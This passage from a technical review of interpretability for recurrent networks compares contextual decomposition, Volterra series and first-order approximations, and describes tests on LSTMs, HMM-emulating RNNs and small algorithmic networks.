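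Of five methods compared on movie and Yelp reviews, only contextual decomposition scored "favorite" as positive in "used to be my favorite". Another test used movie reviews that contained a long passage of the opposite sentiment to the review as a whole. On a statistic from 0 to 1 for how well the scores separate positive passages from negative ones, contextual decomposition reached 0.74 and the other methods at most 0.61. Its interaction scores also distinguished negations that make a phrase positive ("isn't a bad film") from those that make it negative ("isn't very interesting"). Setting words to zero one at a time also gives interaction scores, but the scores for the two kinds of negation overlapped considerably.

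In the tests, the scores agreed with human labels of phrases and, for single words, with the coefficients of a simpler model. Murdoch and colleagues did not test whether the scores predicted the effect of changing something inside the LSTM. Agreement with human labels is reassuring, but a network could reach a correct answer for reasons people would not expect.

The sum is exact, but the way it divides credit is partly a convention. The method assigns interactions between gates to $\gamma$, but splits interactions inside a tanh or sigmoid among the parts. Splitting the output gate did not improve the results, so the method leaves it whole, and $\beta$ still depends on words outside the phrase. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the method therefore only approximates the effect of particular words, and uses the remaining nonlinearity to measure how strongly parts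 of a sentence depend on each other.

A Volterra series would divide the credit differently. To sum all the terms that involve only a given phrase, one runs the network with every other input held at its operating-point value. For the first input in the two-unit example, this gives 0.238 instead of 0.161 and leaves the interaction of −0.153 as a separate term. The Volterra coefficients also apply to every sequence within the radius of convergence. A contextual decomposition must be recomputed for each sentence, so its explanation of why the LSTM rated one review as negative does not provide a rule for the next review.

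### Newer tests on recurrent networks

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* gives a 2025 example in which a first-order expansion explains very little. Its noise-driven ReLU networks imitate a hidden Markov model, which jumps at random between a few hidden states. Under noise, the network's state stays in one slow region for a while and then moves quickly to another. An expansion around the single fixed point where all trajectories end without noise does not reveal these jumps.

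The second-order heuristic, based on squared first-order effects, was more useful. Some of its largest entries belonged to six units that become active just as a jump begins. In the network for two hidden states, these units form two groups of three, one for each direction of the jump. Silencing a group trapped the state in its current region, and doubling the group's activity made the state overshoot the next one. The same changes to control units left the jumps intact, which confirmed that the six units start the jumps. But *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* also used other evidence to find these units, including their activity and connections, and the heuristic alone does not predict when a jump will occur.

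Researchers can also test a first-order description by substitution. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trains recurrent networks to read a sequence into a hidden state, from which a second network, the decoder, produces an output such as the reversed sequence. It then approximates the final hidden state with a combination of vectors for the items and vectors for their positions. This approximation is usually a sum with one term per item, which depends on the item and its position, so with one-hot inputs it is a fitted first-order series. The test replaces the true state with the approximation and checks whether the decoder still gives the correct output. This is more demanding than measuring the explained variance, because a small error in the state can greatly affect the decoder's output. The substitution happens only once, at the end of the sequence, so it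 does not show how errors would build up if the approximation replaced every update.

Linear approximations also caused some of the failures in Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's benchmark, in networks that were not recurrent. In one task, Astra had to merge two image classifiers. It noticed that the features entering certain ReLU units could never be negative, and that most of these units had no negative weights or biases. Those units were therefore exactly linear on every possible photograph, and all 70 merged networks passed. In another task, Astra treated some ReLU units as linear without checking that their preactivations were never negative. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani restored the ReLU in those units for one failed merge, the loss of accuracy disappeared. The units of a tanh network are never exactly linear, so a first-order approximation of the network needs a similar check on the range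 of its preactivations.

Even very small trained networks remain hard to explain quantitatively. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with at most 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The goal is to estimate a network's behavior from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The center would consider this a major research breakthrough for most of the larger networks, including a recurrent one with 432 parameters. By comparison, each GRU that Sun and Lu trained on reviews had 300 units and 270,000 recurrent weights.
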